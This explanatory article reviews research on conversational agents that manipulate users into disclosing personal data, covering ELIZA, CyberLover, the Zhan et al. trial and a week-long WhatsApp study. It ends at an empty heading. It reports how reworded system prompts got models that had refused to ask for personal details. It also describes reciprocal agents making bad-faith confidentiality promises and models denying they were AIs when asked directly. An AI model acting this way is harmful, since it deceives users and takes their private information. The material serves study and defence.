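# Human-like conversational agents that manipulate users and collect their personal data

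## What these agents do and what they hide

A conversational agent is a program that converses with people in text or speech, such as a customer-service chatbot, a companion app or a general assistant like ChatGPT. An operator can also use one against the people who talk to it, to collect their personal details, change their opinions, or get them to install an app or send money. Some of these agents pass as human, while others openly present themselves as machines and hide only the goal their operator gave them.

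### The parts of an agent

Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next words in a passage. After this training, the model writes fluently but converses poorly. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, keep up a persona and avoid unsafe replies, as Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, their study of automation in romance fraud.

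The operator then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives along with the conversation and the user does not see. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to be polite and stick to questions about accounts. A persona prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to play a particular human character, with a job, a home town and a past. Persona prompts are useful for writing novels and teaching languages, but also for fraud.

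Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built a set of data-gathering agents from freely available models by changing only the system prompt, which takes little skill to write. The models refused when plainly told to ask users for personal information, but complied when the researchers reworded the instruction. Several commercial platforms let outsiders publish agents made in the same way, and OpenAI's store alone held more than three million. Users therefore learn little about an agent's purpose from knowing which company's model it runs on.

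Security specialists use the term social engineering for deceiving people into giving up information, money or access, instead of breaking into a computer. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists several definitions. The narrow ones cover tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broadest also covers fraud and unauthorized access, and it includes associating with a person to gain their trust, the method that matters most for conversational agents.

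Computer scientists use "data extraction" for two different attacks. In this field it means getting personal information out of users in conversation. In much of the technical literature it means recovering text that a model memorised during training. In that second attack, the attacker questions the model, and the victims may never have spoken to it. Zhan and colleagues cite one investigation of this kind in which 16.9 percent of the outputs from several well-known models contained memorised personal information. Removing every name from the training data does not stop an agent from asking a user what she earns. The two problems are connected when a company trains its next model on users' conversations, because that model may later leak what those users disclosed.

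### ELIZA and CyberLover

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which is often called the first chatbot. Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never meant to invent one and wanted a platform for research into human-machine conversation. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes how the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It then split the sentence around that word according to a template and combined the pieces with a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" could become "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or reused something the user had typed earlier.

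ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has some reason for asking, and so credits the program with understanding it lacks.

People confided in ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, described his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained that the program understood nothing. Weizenbaum wrote in the 1966 paper that some other users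 were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, although the largest dictionary anyone had tried with it by then held only about 50 keywords. These accounts are anecdotal, since he gave no count of such users and ran no controlled comparison, but the secretary's request shows that a person can treat a conversation as private while knowing that the partner is a machine.

CyberLover, a program that appeared in December 2007, targeted personal data from the start. Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007) reported that a Russian website advertised it as a tool that could flirt with up to ten women at once and persuade them to hand over phone numbers. Buyers could also set it to attract men, send people to a website or get them to top up mobile phone credit, and it stored all the data it collected. Fried's *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* (2007) reported a warning from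 PC Tools, an Australian antivirus firm, that the program compiled a file on each person with their name, contact details and photos.

Both descriptions come from companies with something to sell. CyberLover's seller boasted on its website that no woman had yet noticed she was talking to a program. PC Tools, which sold protection against such programs, admitted to Fried that it had no exact figures on how many people used CyberLover. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General relied on press reports when it passed the warning on to consumers. Although these accounts are good evidence that someone tried to market such a program in 2007, they don't reliably show how well it worked.

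What people are prepared to disclose depends on whom they think they are telling and why. A woman who gives her number to a suitor, for example, has not agreed to have it stored in a database. An employee of the seller told Reuters that the program could find out no more than the user was prepared to provide. That is true of every agent discussed here, but it ignores the fact that users are misled about whom they are telling and why.

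### From first contact to reuse

ELIZA responded only to the user's latest sentence, and its replies no longer made sense once the user stopped acting as a patient. According to PC Tools, CyberLover followed pre-programmed routines. An agent built on a large language model can discuss almost any subject the user raises, and current models pass as human in tests. The operator can give such an agent a new aim by rewriting some instructions in plain language, whereas Weizenbaum had to write new rules for ELIZA.

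The conversations tend to follow a recognisable order: contact, rapport, request, recording and reuse. The clearest description comes from romance-baiting scams, which build emotional trust and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. Contact might begin with a text apparently sent to the wrong number. One trafficked worker said that within the first few conversations he and his colleagues had to learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team used the answers to decide whether the target was worth more time. Workers then built rapport through weeks of daily messages, and finally more senior staff asked for money.

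Almost nothing on that worker's list would seem sensitive, because people share such details whenever they meet. But once a daily schedule and a remark about savings are stored together under one name, they help a fraudster choose a victim and time an approach, and someone else can later use the same file to impersonate that victim. An agent can also help the user and ask for information within a single conversation. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, some agents helped with the participant's request and asked for a personal detail in the same reply.

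Human labour used to limit such manipulation and data collection because someone had to type the messages. Most workers in the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied did nothing else. A program removes much of that limit, which is one reason scam organisations already use language models for parts of the work. It can also keep up many conversations at once and in languages the operator does not speak.

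An agent can also remember each person it talks to. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so an agent that talks to someone for a week needs notes. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built for an experiment summarised each day's chat and loaded the summaries the next morning. If a participant mentioned a worry on Monday, the agent could ask about it kindly on Friday. An operator who uses such notes to make an agent seem attentive and build rapport also gets a file on the user without extra effort.

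### Hidden identity and hidden purpose

An agent's identity is hidden when users are not told whether they are talking to a machine, or are misled about it. Its purpose is hidden when users do not know what the operator has instructed it to achieve. Either can be hidden without the other, which gives four cases.

| | The user knows it is a machine | The user does not know it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
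| **Purpose open** | Weizenbaum's secretary and ELIZA | A judge and a machine in a Turing test |
| **Purpose hidden** | The trial by Zhan and colleagues | The week of messages run by Gressel and colleagues |

The secretary had watched Weizenbaum develop ELIZA, which was designed only to keep a conversation going. Even so, Weizenbaum conceded that the program maintained the illusion of understanding by concealing how little it understood.

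In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person called the interrogator converses by text with one or more witnesses and has to say which of them are human. The test hides the witnesses' identities but not the purpose of the conversation, since the interrogator knows that a witness may be a machine trying to pass as human. An online shop does something similar when it gives its returns chatbot a human name and photograph, but with less warning. The customer mistakes the chatbot for a person but knows what the conversation is for.

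Zhan and colleagues told participants that the study was about their experience of interacting with a conversational AI, and explained only afterwards that some of the agents had been trying to get personal data from them. Gressel and colleagues hid both the AI and the purpose of the study. Participants believed they were getting to know two people for a study of how relationships form online, but one of the two was a language model. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

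Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts left 1,783 comments over roughly four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the invented characters included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers clearly hid the accounts' identity but only partly hid their purpose, since visitors to that forum expect attempts to change their minds. Visitors could not know, however, that the life stories behind the arguments were invented or that researchers were measuring how persuasive the comments were.

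Many well-known experiments on manipulation by AI belong in the lower left cell of the table, because participants know they are talking to a machine but do not know what it is after. These experiments do not measure what an agent could do while posing as a human friend, and their results may overestimate or underestimate it. Some people will be more guarded with an acknowledged machine, while others will be less guarded, like the secretary who typed to a program what she did not want her employer to see. The difference between hidden identity and hidden purpose also matters for remedies, since a label that reads "you are talking to an AI" addresses only the first.

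### How studies express an effect

Researchers in this field mostly measure three outcomes. The first is the amount of personal information an agent obtains. The second is compliance, or doing what the conversation partner asks, such as installing an app. The third is attitude shift, the change in a person's stated agreement with some position, compared with a control group.

A control group goes through the same procedure as the other participants, but without the feature being tested. In a randomized trial, participants are assigned to groups by chance. The groups are then similar on average in age, caution, loneliness and even traits nobody measured, so a clear difference at the end is evidence that the agent caused it. Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve agents, which combined four sets of instructions with three language models. The agents with benign instructions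 served as the control, so the comparison isolates what malicious instructions add to a chatbot. Measuring what a chatbot adds to a plain web form would require a different control. Outside the laboratory, assigning people to an agent does not guarantee exposure, because they may never see the persuasive content.

In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 46 percent of participants complied with the language model's request and 18 percent with the human partner's, a difference of 28 percentage points (the unit for the difference between two percentages). Compliance was also about two and a half times as high with the language model, but that ratio sounds more dramatic and doesn't show how low the starting point was.

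Attitude scales differ from study to study, so researchers often express changes in attitude in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. On a five-point scale of attitudes to security, participants in the study by Zhan and colleagues averaged 3.67, with a standard deviation of 0.76. An intervention that raised the average by 0.38 points would have an effect of half a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 69 percent of it.

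A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because of chance in who took part. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. The 46 percent above is about ten of 22 participants, compared with about four for the human partner. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 27 to 65 percent. With 220 participants, the same share would have an interval of roughly 39 to 52 percent. Neither interval accounts for how the researchers recruited participants, who were volunteers from one university's community and its networks.

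## Measuring how much personal information an agent obtains

To measure how much personal information an agent obtains, a researcher needs people to talk to it, a comparison agent, a rule for what counts as personal information, and a way to check whether the answers are true. The trial by Zhan and colleagues had all of these, but its main finding depends heavily on the choice of measure.

### Four strategies and three models

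The researchers wrote four sets of instructions for the agents. The benign agents just chatted. The direct agents asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation. The user-benefit agents first did what the participant wanted, such as suggesting books, and then asked for personal information. This strategy relies on people's willingness to give up some privacy in return for something useful.

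The reciprocal agents also helped participants and asked for personal information, but they added sympathy. They acknowledged participants' feelings and avoided judging them. People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them, but a program has no personal history to share, so the agents told short stories about other people's experiences instead. They also promised confidentiality, a promise that an operator who wants the data makes in bad faith.

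A human-like appearance may also help an agent obtain slightly more personal information. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an experiment in which 10 percent of people skipped or dodged at least one question from a human-like chatbot, and about 15 percent did so with a robot-like one. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance unless the groups were large.

The trial's three models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models are usually more capable, and the researchers expected the largest to obtain the most personal information.

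The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person received $4 for about 20 minutes, including the time spent on a questionnaire. The chat page offered some example openings, but participants could talk about anything. Of the 600 people who finished, the researchers excluded 60 who failed an attention check, 30 who had hardly interacted with their agent and 8 who gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire.

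Excluding people after random assignment can distort a trial. If a pushy agent made some participants stop typing, leaving them out would make that agent look more successful than it was. The remaining groups were similar in size, with 40 to 45 people per agent, which suggests any such distortion was small.

The questionnaire asked how risky the conversation had felt, how much participants trusted the agent, and whether they had given false or incomplete answers. Participants were then debriefed and could withdraw their data without penalty. The researchers had to wait until the debriefing to reveal the study's purpose, because participants who knew about the requests for personal data would have watched out for them.

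### Counting the disclosures

The researchers drew up 103 categories of personal data, including names, national ID numbers and credit card details, from American and European privacy rules and earlier research. They then used NuExtract, a language model trained to extract specified facts from ordinary text, to search every conversation for these data. Each participant's score was the number of data points it found.

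An automated count needs checking against a human reader. One of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand, five from each agent, with 1,612 turns in all. They then compared the two sets of codes using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agreed on 91 percent of items and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, kappa would be 0.41 / 0.50, or 0.82. The trial's kappa was 0.818, which researchers usually regard as high. Presidio, an older Microsoft tool for finding personal data, reached only 0.32 on the same task.

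Kappa shows that the program and the human reader largely agreed on what was personal information, but not whether that information was true. The count gives a hobby the same weight as a medical diagnosis, so two participants with equal counts may have taken very different risks. Zhan and colleagues intended the count for comparing agents, not as an absolute measure of how much people disclose.

### What the agents obtained

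Agents using any of the three malicious strategies obtained significantly more personal information than the benign agents, whose scores clustered around zero. The direct and user-benefit agents obtained the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal agents obtained less than those two but more than the benign agents.

| Strategy | Data points obtained | Perceived privacy risk | People with confirmed false answers (40 in all) |
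|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | Close to zero | Lower | 3 |
| **Direct** | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher | 16 |
| **User-benefit** | Most, level with direct | Higher | 17 |
| **Reciprocal** | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lower | 4 |

Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they were careful with sensitive facts or because the agents rarely asked for them.

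The researchers compared the groups using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all 502 participants by score and compares the ranks across groups. Dividing the test statistic by the number of participants minus one gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in ranks a factor accounts for. Strategy accounts for about 44 percent (218.96 / 501) and the choice of model for about 3 percent (14.08 / 501). The strategy figure includes the large gap between the benign agents and all the others.

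The largest model obtained significantly more personal information than the two smaller ones, but this may have been due as much to persistence as to skill. The Mistral agents often stopped asking after two or three exchanges. The large Llama model tended to ask several questions at once, and some participants complained about this. One of them had mentioned looking for a new career and liking video games, and got three questions in a single reply.

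The direct and user-benefit strategies also overlapped in practice. Although the direct agents had no instruction to help first, 54.1 percent of them did so before asking for data. This may be why the two strategies had such similar results.

### The comparison with a web form

To see what conversation adds to simply asking for personal details on a form, Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and showed them an optional form before a promised chat. The form offered a more personalised experience in return for details such as age, income and religion, and included a space for anything else.

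Only 12 of the 50 people given the form, or 24 percent, entered anything. In the two groups chosen for comparison, which both used the largest model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something with the user-benefit strategy and 40 of 43 did with the reciprocal strategy. The 95 percent confidence interval for the form is roughly 14 to 37 percent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

The conversations also produced more intimate information than the form did. One participant asked a reciprocal agent for honeymoon advice, and it asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the match. This information about the mother was recorded without anyone asking her. The most personal answer in the form's open space was that someone loved their family and enjoyed reading.

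Several differences between the form and the chats could have contributed to the gap. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, which the chats lacked. The form also asked for data before participants had received any help. The researchers chose the two agent groups because they had been the most successful, which makes the gap look larger than it would in a comparison with all the malicious agents.

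The paper's comparison of response rates is weaker because it compares shares of questions with a share of people. Participants answered 84 and 88 percent of the personal questions that the two agents asked, whereas 6 percent of people filled in every field of the form. Someone who completed 13 of the form's 15 fields would not count toward the 6 percent, but someone who answered the same share of an agent's questions would be above average.

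### The figure of 12.5 times

King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) said that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, but did not explain the calculation or name the groups compared. The figure does not appear in the text of the paper, in the slides that Zhan and colleagues prepared for the conference, or in *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary from their own research group, HASP Lab, so there is no published calculation to check.

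The ratio is probably one malicious group's score divided by a benign group's score. If so, it depends heavily on the small denominator. A malicious agent that obtained ten data points would score 12.5 times as much as a benign agent that obtained 0.8, but only five times as much as one that obtained two. The words "up to" also suggest that the university chose the largest of several ratios, which is more likely than the others to be partly due to chance.

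The form comparison is a better source for a number from this trial because it gives the number of people counted on each side. The paper's tests support the claim that malicious instructions greatly increase disclosure, so that claim does not depend on the 12.5 figure.

### Which strategy was the most effective

Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because participants were less suspicious of the reciprocal agents and lied to them less. However, the direct and user-benefit agents obtained significantly more data points. The paper's wording is unclear about this distinction in places, and press coverage missed it. Desmarais (2025), in *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, reported for Euronews that the empathetic chatbots had "extracted the most information", which contradicts the paper's own count.

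In the questionnaire, participants felt that the direct and user-benefit agents asked for too much and that their questions were less relevant and less justified. They trusted the reciprocal agents about as much as the benign ones. One participant said the agent had asked politely and had not asked for anything too sensitive, "so I didn't really mind". José Such, one of the authors, said in the Universitat Politècnica de València's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025) that users notice strange questions with some strategies but not with those that exploit the social side of conversation.

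A minority of participants objected to the reciprocal agents, finding the stories about other people inauthentic and unnecessary coming from a machine. No participants complained about the supportive tone.

To check whether people reported their own lying accurately, the researchers randomly sampled 70 people who said they had given the agent false data and 70 who said they had not. They compared what these people had told the agent with the age, gender, country and similar details in their Prolific records, which was possible only where such details had come up in the chat. Of the 41 people who admitted lying and could be checked, 40 had given false data. Of the 20 who said they had been truthful and could be checked, 17 had given matching data. People's own reports of lying were therefore fairly reliable.

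Of the 40 confirmed cases, 16 had talked to a direct agent and four to a reciprocal one. The groups were of similar size, so false answers were perhaps four times as common with the direct agents. To see how this affects the ranking, suppose that a direct agent obtains ten data points per conversation and a reciprocal agent seven. These numbers and the shares of false answers below are invented, except for the four-to-one ratio between the shares.

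| | Direct agent | Reciprocal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data points obtained | 10 | 7 |
| True data points if 20% and 5% are false | 8.0 | 6.65 |
| True data points if 40% and 10% are false | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The direct agent obtains more true data points than the reciprocal agent if few answers are false, but the reciprocal agent overtakes it if more are. The ranking changes when about 9 percent of the reciprocal agent's data points and about 36 percent of the direct agent's are false. The trial does not show which case applied, because the researchers counted how many people had lied, not what share of the data points were false.

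The reciprocal agent's advantage grows if the operator needs several correct details about the same person, for example to answer a bank's security questions. If 20 percent of the answers given to the direct agent are false and 5 percent of those given to the reciprocal agent are, and each answer is false independently of the others, the direct agent would get three correct details about 51 percent of the time and the reciprocal agent about 86 percent. People who lie about their age probably lie about other things too, which would narrow this gap.

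The ranking is defensible if "effective" means obtaining reliable data without arousing suspicion, but wrong if it means obtaining the most data. A later study, *Power of Words* (2025), also notes that users who perceive a high risk sometimes invent answers, which makes specific sensitive facts hard to obtain. Anyone testing an agent should report the number of data points, their sensitivity, the share that is false and the user's suspicion separately, because a single score hides these trade-offs.

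### How far the trial applies to other users and agents

Each participant had completed at least 500 paid tasks on Prolific, with an approval rate of 98 percent or more. They may have cooperated more readily than ordinary users, or trusted the agent because a university was running the study. However, some lied to the agents about details that Prolific already held, which is some evidence that they did not trust the agents completely.

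Each participant also had only one short session, so the trial may understate how useful the reciprocal strategy is to an operator. Low suspicion matters little if the operator never contacts the user again, but it could matter a great deal over a week of messages, because a suspicious user would stop replying.

The trial used small models that are now old. The researchers gave sample prompts to these models and to GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, and got similar responses, but this comparison involved no real users. Newer models converse better and might obtain more personal information, but commercial providers may have trained theirs to refuse instructions to collect it more firmly. The trial does not show which effect is larger.

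All the participants knew they were talking to a machine. Some said so when it asked personal questions, and one objected, "You're just an AI". An agent posing as a person would not have faced that objection, though it might have faced others.

### Inferring what users do not state

An agent can infer personal information without asking for it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of how well language models infer personal attributes from ordinary text. In its best-known example, someone complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is associated with this traffic manoeuvre.

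The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading each profile and recording what they could establish about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Nine language models then tried to infer the same attributes from the comments alone. The best results were about 85 percent correct on the first guess and 95 percent within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour and 240 times the speed.

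These percentages measure how often the models agreed with careful human readers about attributes those readers could make out. They do not show that a model can work out 85 percent of the facts about any Reddit user. The researchers chose forums where personal attributes were likely to come up, and the readers had no independent record of who the writers were. They found 1,184 labels out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each profile), and the models were tested only on labels that met a minimum level of certainty. 311 of the labels were for sex, which a random guess would often get right.

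Inference matters because harmless details can identify people when combined. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work showing that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about half of the US population. Participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues freely gave their gender, along with their age and country, which are less precise forms of date of birth and location.

Staab and colleagues also described how a chatbot could steer a conversation to infer personal information. The operator gives it a public task, such as planning a trip, and a hidden task of learning about the user. After each message, the chatbot updates its guesses about the user and writes its next reply to draw out the information it still lacks. For example, it could infer a user's age without asking for it by getting the user to reminisce about school. The researchers tested this only in simulation,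 without real users, so the results show that the method is feasible but not how often it would work.

A more recent study, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), used 240 profiles from a large American health survey. One language model played each person in a chat about their troubles and was instructed to treat personal details as private. Another played a supportive chatbot and had not seen the profile. A model then read the conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes of the person, with up to three guesses for each.

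On average, the model found evidence for about nine of the 21 attributes. Its first guess was correct 76.5 percent of the time, which gave it roughly seven attributes, or 33 percent of the profile. When any of three guesses could count, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent and the recovered share to 41 percent. However, the three-guess figures overstate the model's accuracy, because one attribute was a distress scale with only three levels, so three different guesses were bound to include the right one.

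Characters revealed only slightly more personal information in long conversations than in short ones, and the most distressed characters revealed no more than the others. In the worst case, a single chat was enough to reconstruct the profile of a 43-year-old female medical practitioner who lived with her child and had been diagnosed with anxiety and depression.

The study's main weakness is that its people and conversations were invented. Wang and colleagues compared the invented conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found almost the same average number of attributes, 9.03 against 9.11. But how often particular attributes came through differed greatly. The level of a person's depression came through in 86 percent of the invented conversations and 27 percent of the real ones, while sex came through in 25 percent of the invented ones and 86 percent of the real ones.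 The study therefore probably overestimates how much such chats reveal about mental health and underestimates how much they reveal about who the person is.

The method also counts an age the user states outright the same as one the model deduces from hints. The 33 percent is therefore the total a reader can recover from a conversation, and only part of it comes from inference. A better test would separate stated from deduced information and compare the model with someone who always guesses the most common answer.

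*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) objects more broadly that researchers in such studies tend to use clean text that they know contains personal clues, and to search for a fixed list of attributes. Real conversations are messier, and much of what people type has nothing to do with who they are. On the other hand, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that leakage builds up over repeated interactions, so a result from one conversation may understate what an agent learns about a regular user.

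Inference also makes it harder for users to protect themselves. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), people sometimes edit sensitive details out of their messages, but they fall short because the work is tedious. Software can do this work automatically, but it misses context. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer attributes such as age and location from clues like regional slang, even after an anonymisation tool had processed the text.

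Zhan and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own data. They had permission to publish anonymised conversations but decided against it because, although names and addresses were easy to replace, a participant's account of when they finished a doctorate, changed jobs and launched a course could still identify them. Giving false answers may protect users somewhat, but the researchers warn that a model can draw correct conclusions from partly inaccurate information. They add that few studies have examined how well models do this.

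### What people tell ordinary chatbots

Researchers also need to know how much personal information people disclose unprompted, so they can tell how much a malicious agent adds. Surveys give one estimate. In *From Awareness to Practice*, presented in February 2026, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 American chatbot users which kinds of data they were reluctant to share. Most named credit card numbers (94.8 percent), social security numbers (91.4 percent) and medical information (70 percent), while fewer named income (28.8 percent) or age (14.6 percent). The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, and their sample was younger and better educated than the American population.

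These answers fit the trial by Zhan and colleagues, in which age was among the facts people disclosed most often. They also show why a warning about passwords and card numbers would do little to protect users from such an agent. Most users are already wary of sharing those, and the agent can build a useful profile without them.

Reluctance does not always stop people from sharing, though. In *'AI is from the devil.'*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people, including some who did not use chatbots, and asked the chatbot users what they shared. Users rarely shared identifiers or account credentials, but they often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions. Together, the two surveys suggest that researchers who ask only how comfortable people are with sharing will underestimate how much health information they disclose. The surveys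 asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that individuals act against their own preferences.

Studying chat logs avoids relying on people's memory. Zhan and colleagues summarise two such studies. One examined ShareGPT52K, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that users had entered private medical records and payslips. The other examined WildChat, another collection, and found disclosures about health, relationships and personal preferences that went well beyond names and addresses. However, researchers usually cannot tell whether what someone typed was true.

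People in these logs volunteered intimate facts to ordinary chatbots, whereas the benign agents in the trial obtained almost nothing, probably because people were talking to them for different reasons. A paid participant with 20 minutes to fill has no need to mention a payslip, but someone worried about a tax deduction may paste in the whole payslip. If the benign agents had been helping people with real problems, they would probably have obtained much more. The ratio of personal information obtained by malicious agents to that obtained by benign agents would then have been smaller, even if the malicious agents had collected just as much.

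## Measuring trust and compliance over a week of messages

Participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues talked for about 20 minutes to what they knew was a machine, whereas romance fraud takes weeks and its targets believe they are writing to a person. Gressel and colleagues came closer to those conditions in a seven-day WhatsApp experiment, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. To their knowledge, it was the first study of how people come to trust a language model over several days while believing it is human.

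### Seven days with two partners

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers, four for a pilot and 32 for the main study. The 22 who finished the main study were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had a university degree. Each participant exchanged messages with a human partner and a machine partner for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Because everyone had both partners, an unusually trusting participant would raise both scores, and the difference between them would still be informative.

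The human partners came from the first author's university, received six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular work. Human and machine partners had similar invented life stories and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. The plan moved from small talk to more personal subjects. Each partner posed as someone of the opposite gender to the participant, as scammers often do, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

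An ethics board approved the deception, accepting that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people also can't be sure who is writing, and that telling participants the truth in advance would have defeated the study's purpose. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links, pictures and calls. Software searched the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both chats and led to a phone call the same day, and a severe one would have ended the participant's involvement. Neither type of alert occurred. After the week, the researchers explained the deception and offered to delete participants' data.

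Some participants were upset. One wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers had limited the study to a week partly because they worried about this kind of attachment.

### What makes a machine plausible for a week

People would soon recognize a language model on its own, because it answers at once in long, tidy paragraphs, never writes first and doesn't keep track of the time between messages. The researchers therefore built software around the model to make it text more like a person with a job. The agent waited a little before replying, went offline at night and wrote short, casual messages with the occasional typo. When a chat went quiet, it sometimes started a new one, unless the participant had already said goodnight. It also kept the daily summaries described earlier, and its character's life went on between conversations. On the fourth day the character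 was ill, which invited sympathy.

Most of this plausibility came from the surrounding software, so a safety team that tests only the underlying model in a chat window will underestimate what a finished agent can do.

The agent forgot one participant's name and introduced itself to someone a second time, but people accepted its apologies for being forgetful. Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was a machine, usually because it knew so much. One became suspicious because the partner was so kind, and asked whether he was using AI to answer. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. According to Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), only one participant worked out without help that a partner was a machine.

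When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see warning signs as obvious once the outcome is known. But picking the machine afterwards was also easier than detecting it during the week, when nothing had prompted participants to suspect one. They only had to choose the more machine-like of two partners, and faint clues are enough for that.

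Asking the partner directly did not reveal that it was an AI. The researchers gave their agent's instructions to three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) and asked each one five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times per question. None of the 300 replies admitted it. Greenberg reports a newer test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro also never admitted being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 said they were AIs when told that the deception was unethical and that they should admit it. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude in none. Users can therefore learn something from an admission but very little from a denial.

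Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model used in the experiment was no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money. Their own experiment covered only the friendly phase, when a provider has much less to notice.

### The trust scores

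At the end of the week, participants rated statements about each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements came from three published questionnaires, one of which has separate parts for reliability and emotional trust. The researchers averaged the results into an overall trust score.

| Scale | What it asks about | Difference in favour of the machine (standardised) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
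| **Emotional trust** | Whether the partner would want to listen to a confidence | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| **Connection** | Feeling more positive or less lonely after chatting | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| **Reliableness** | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| **Trust in online communication** | Trusting the partner and feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| **Overall** | Average of the above | 0.64 | 0.007 |

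A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if participants trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the machine did better on emotional trust, connection and the overall score, but not on reliableness or trust in online communication. The results on those two measures also favoured the machine, but 22 people are too few to tell a modest advantage from none. The online scale is the most relevant to data extraction because it includes questions about sharing personal details, so the experiment is weaker evidence on this than the overall score suggests.

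Running several tests also raises the chance that one comes out significant by luck. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for the five tests here. The results for emotional trust and overall trust meet this stricter threshold, but the result for connection does not.

Greenberg reports average overall scores of 3.78 for the machine and 3.31 for the human partner, a difference of 0.47 points. The standardised differences in the table, which Gressel and colleagues label r, match the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. That standard deviation must therefore be about 0.47 / 0.64, or 0.74 points. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.14 to 0.80 points, so the machine's advantage could be barely noticeable or most of a scale point.

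Participants also sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the machine and the rest to the human. The researchers take this as a sign of greater engagement, and one participant called the machine's company "almost addictive". But a partner that replies within minutes and restarts stalled chats will receive more messages regardless of what it writes. Constant availability helps an operator, but a scam organisation can also provide it by having several workers share an account.

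### The request to install an app

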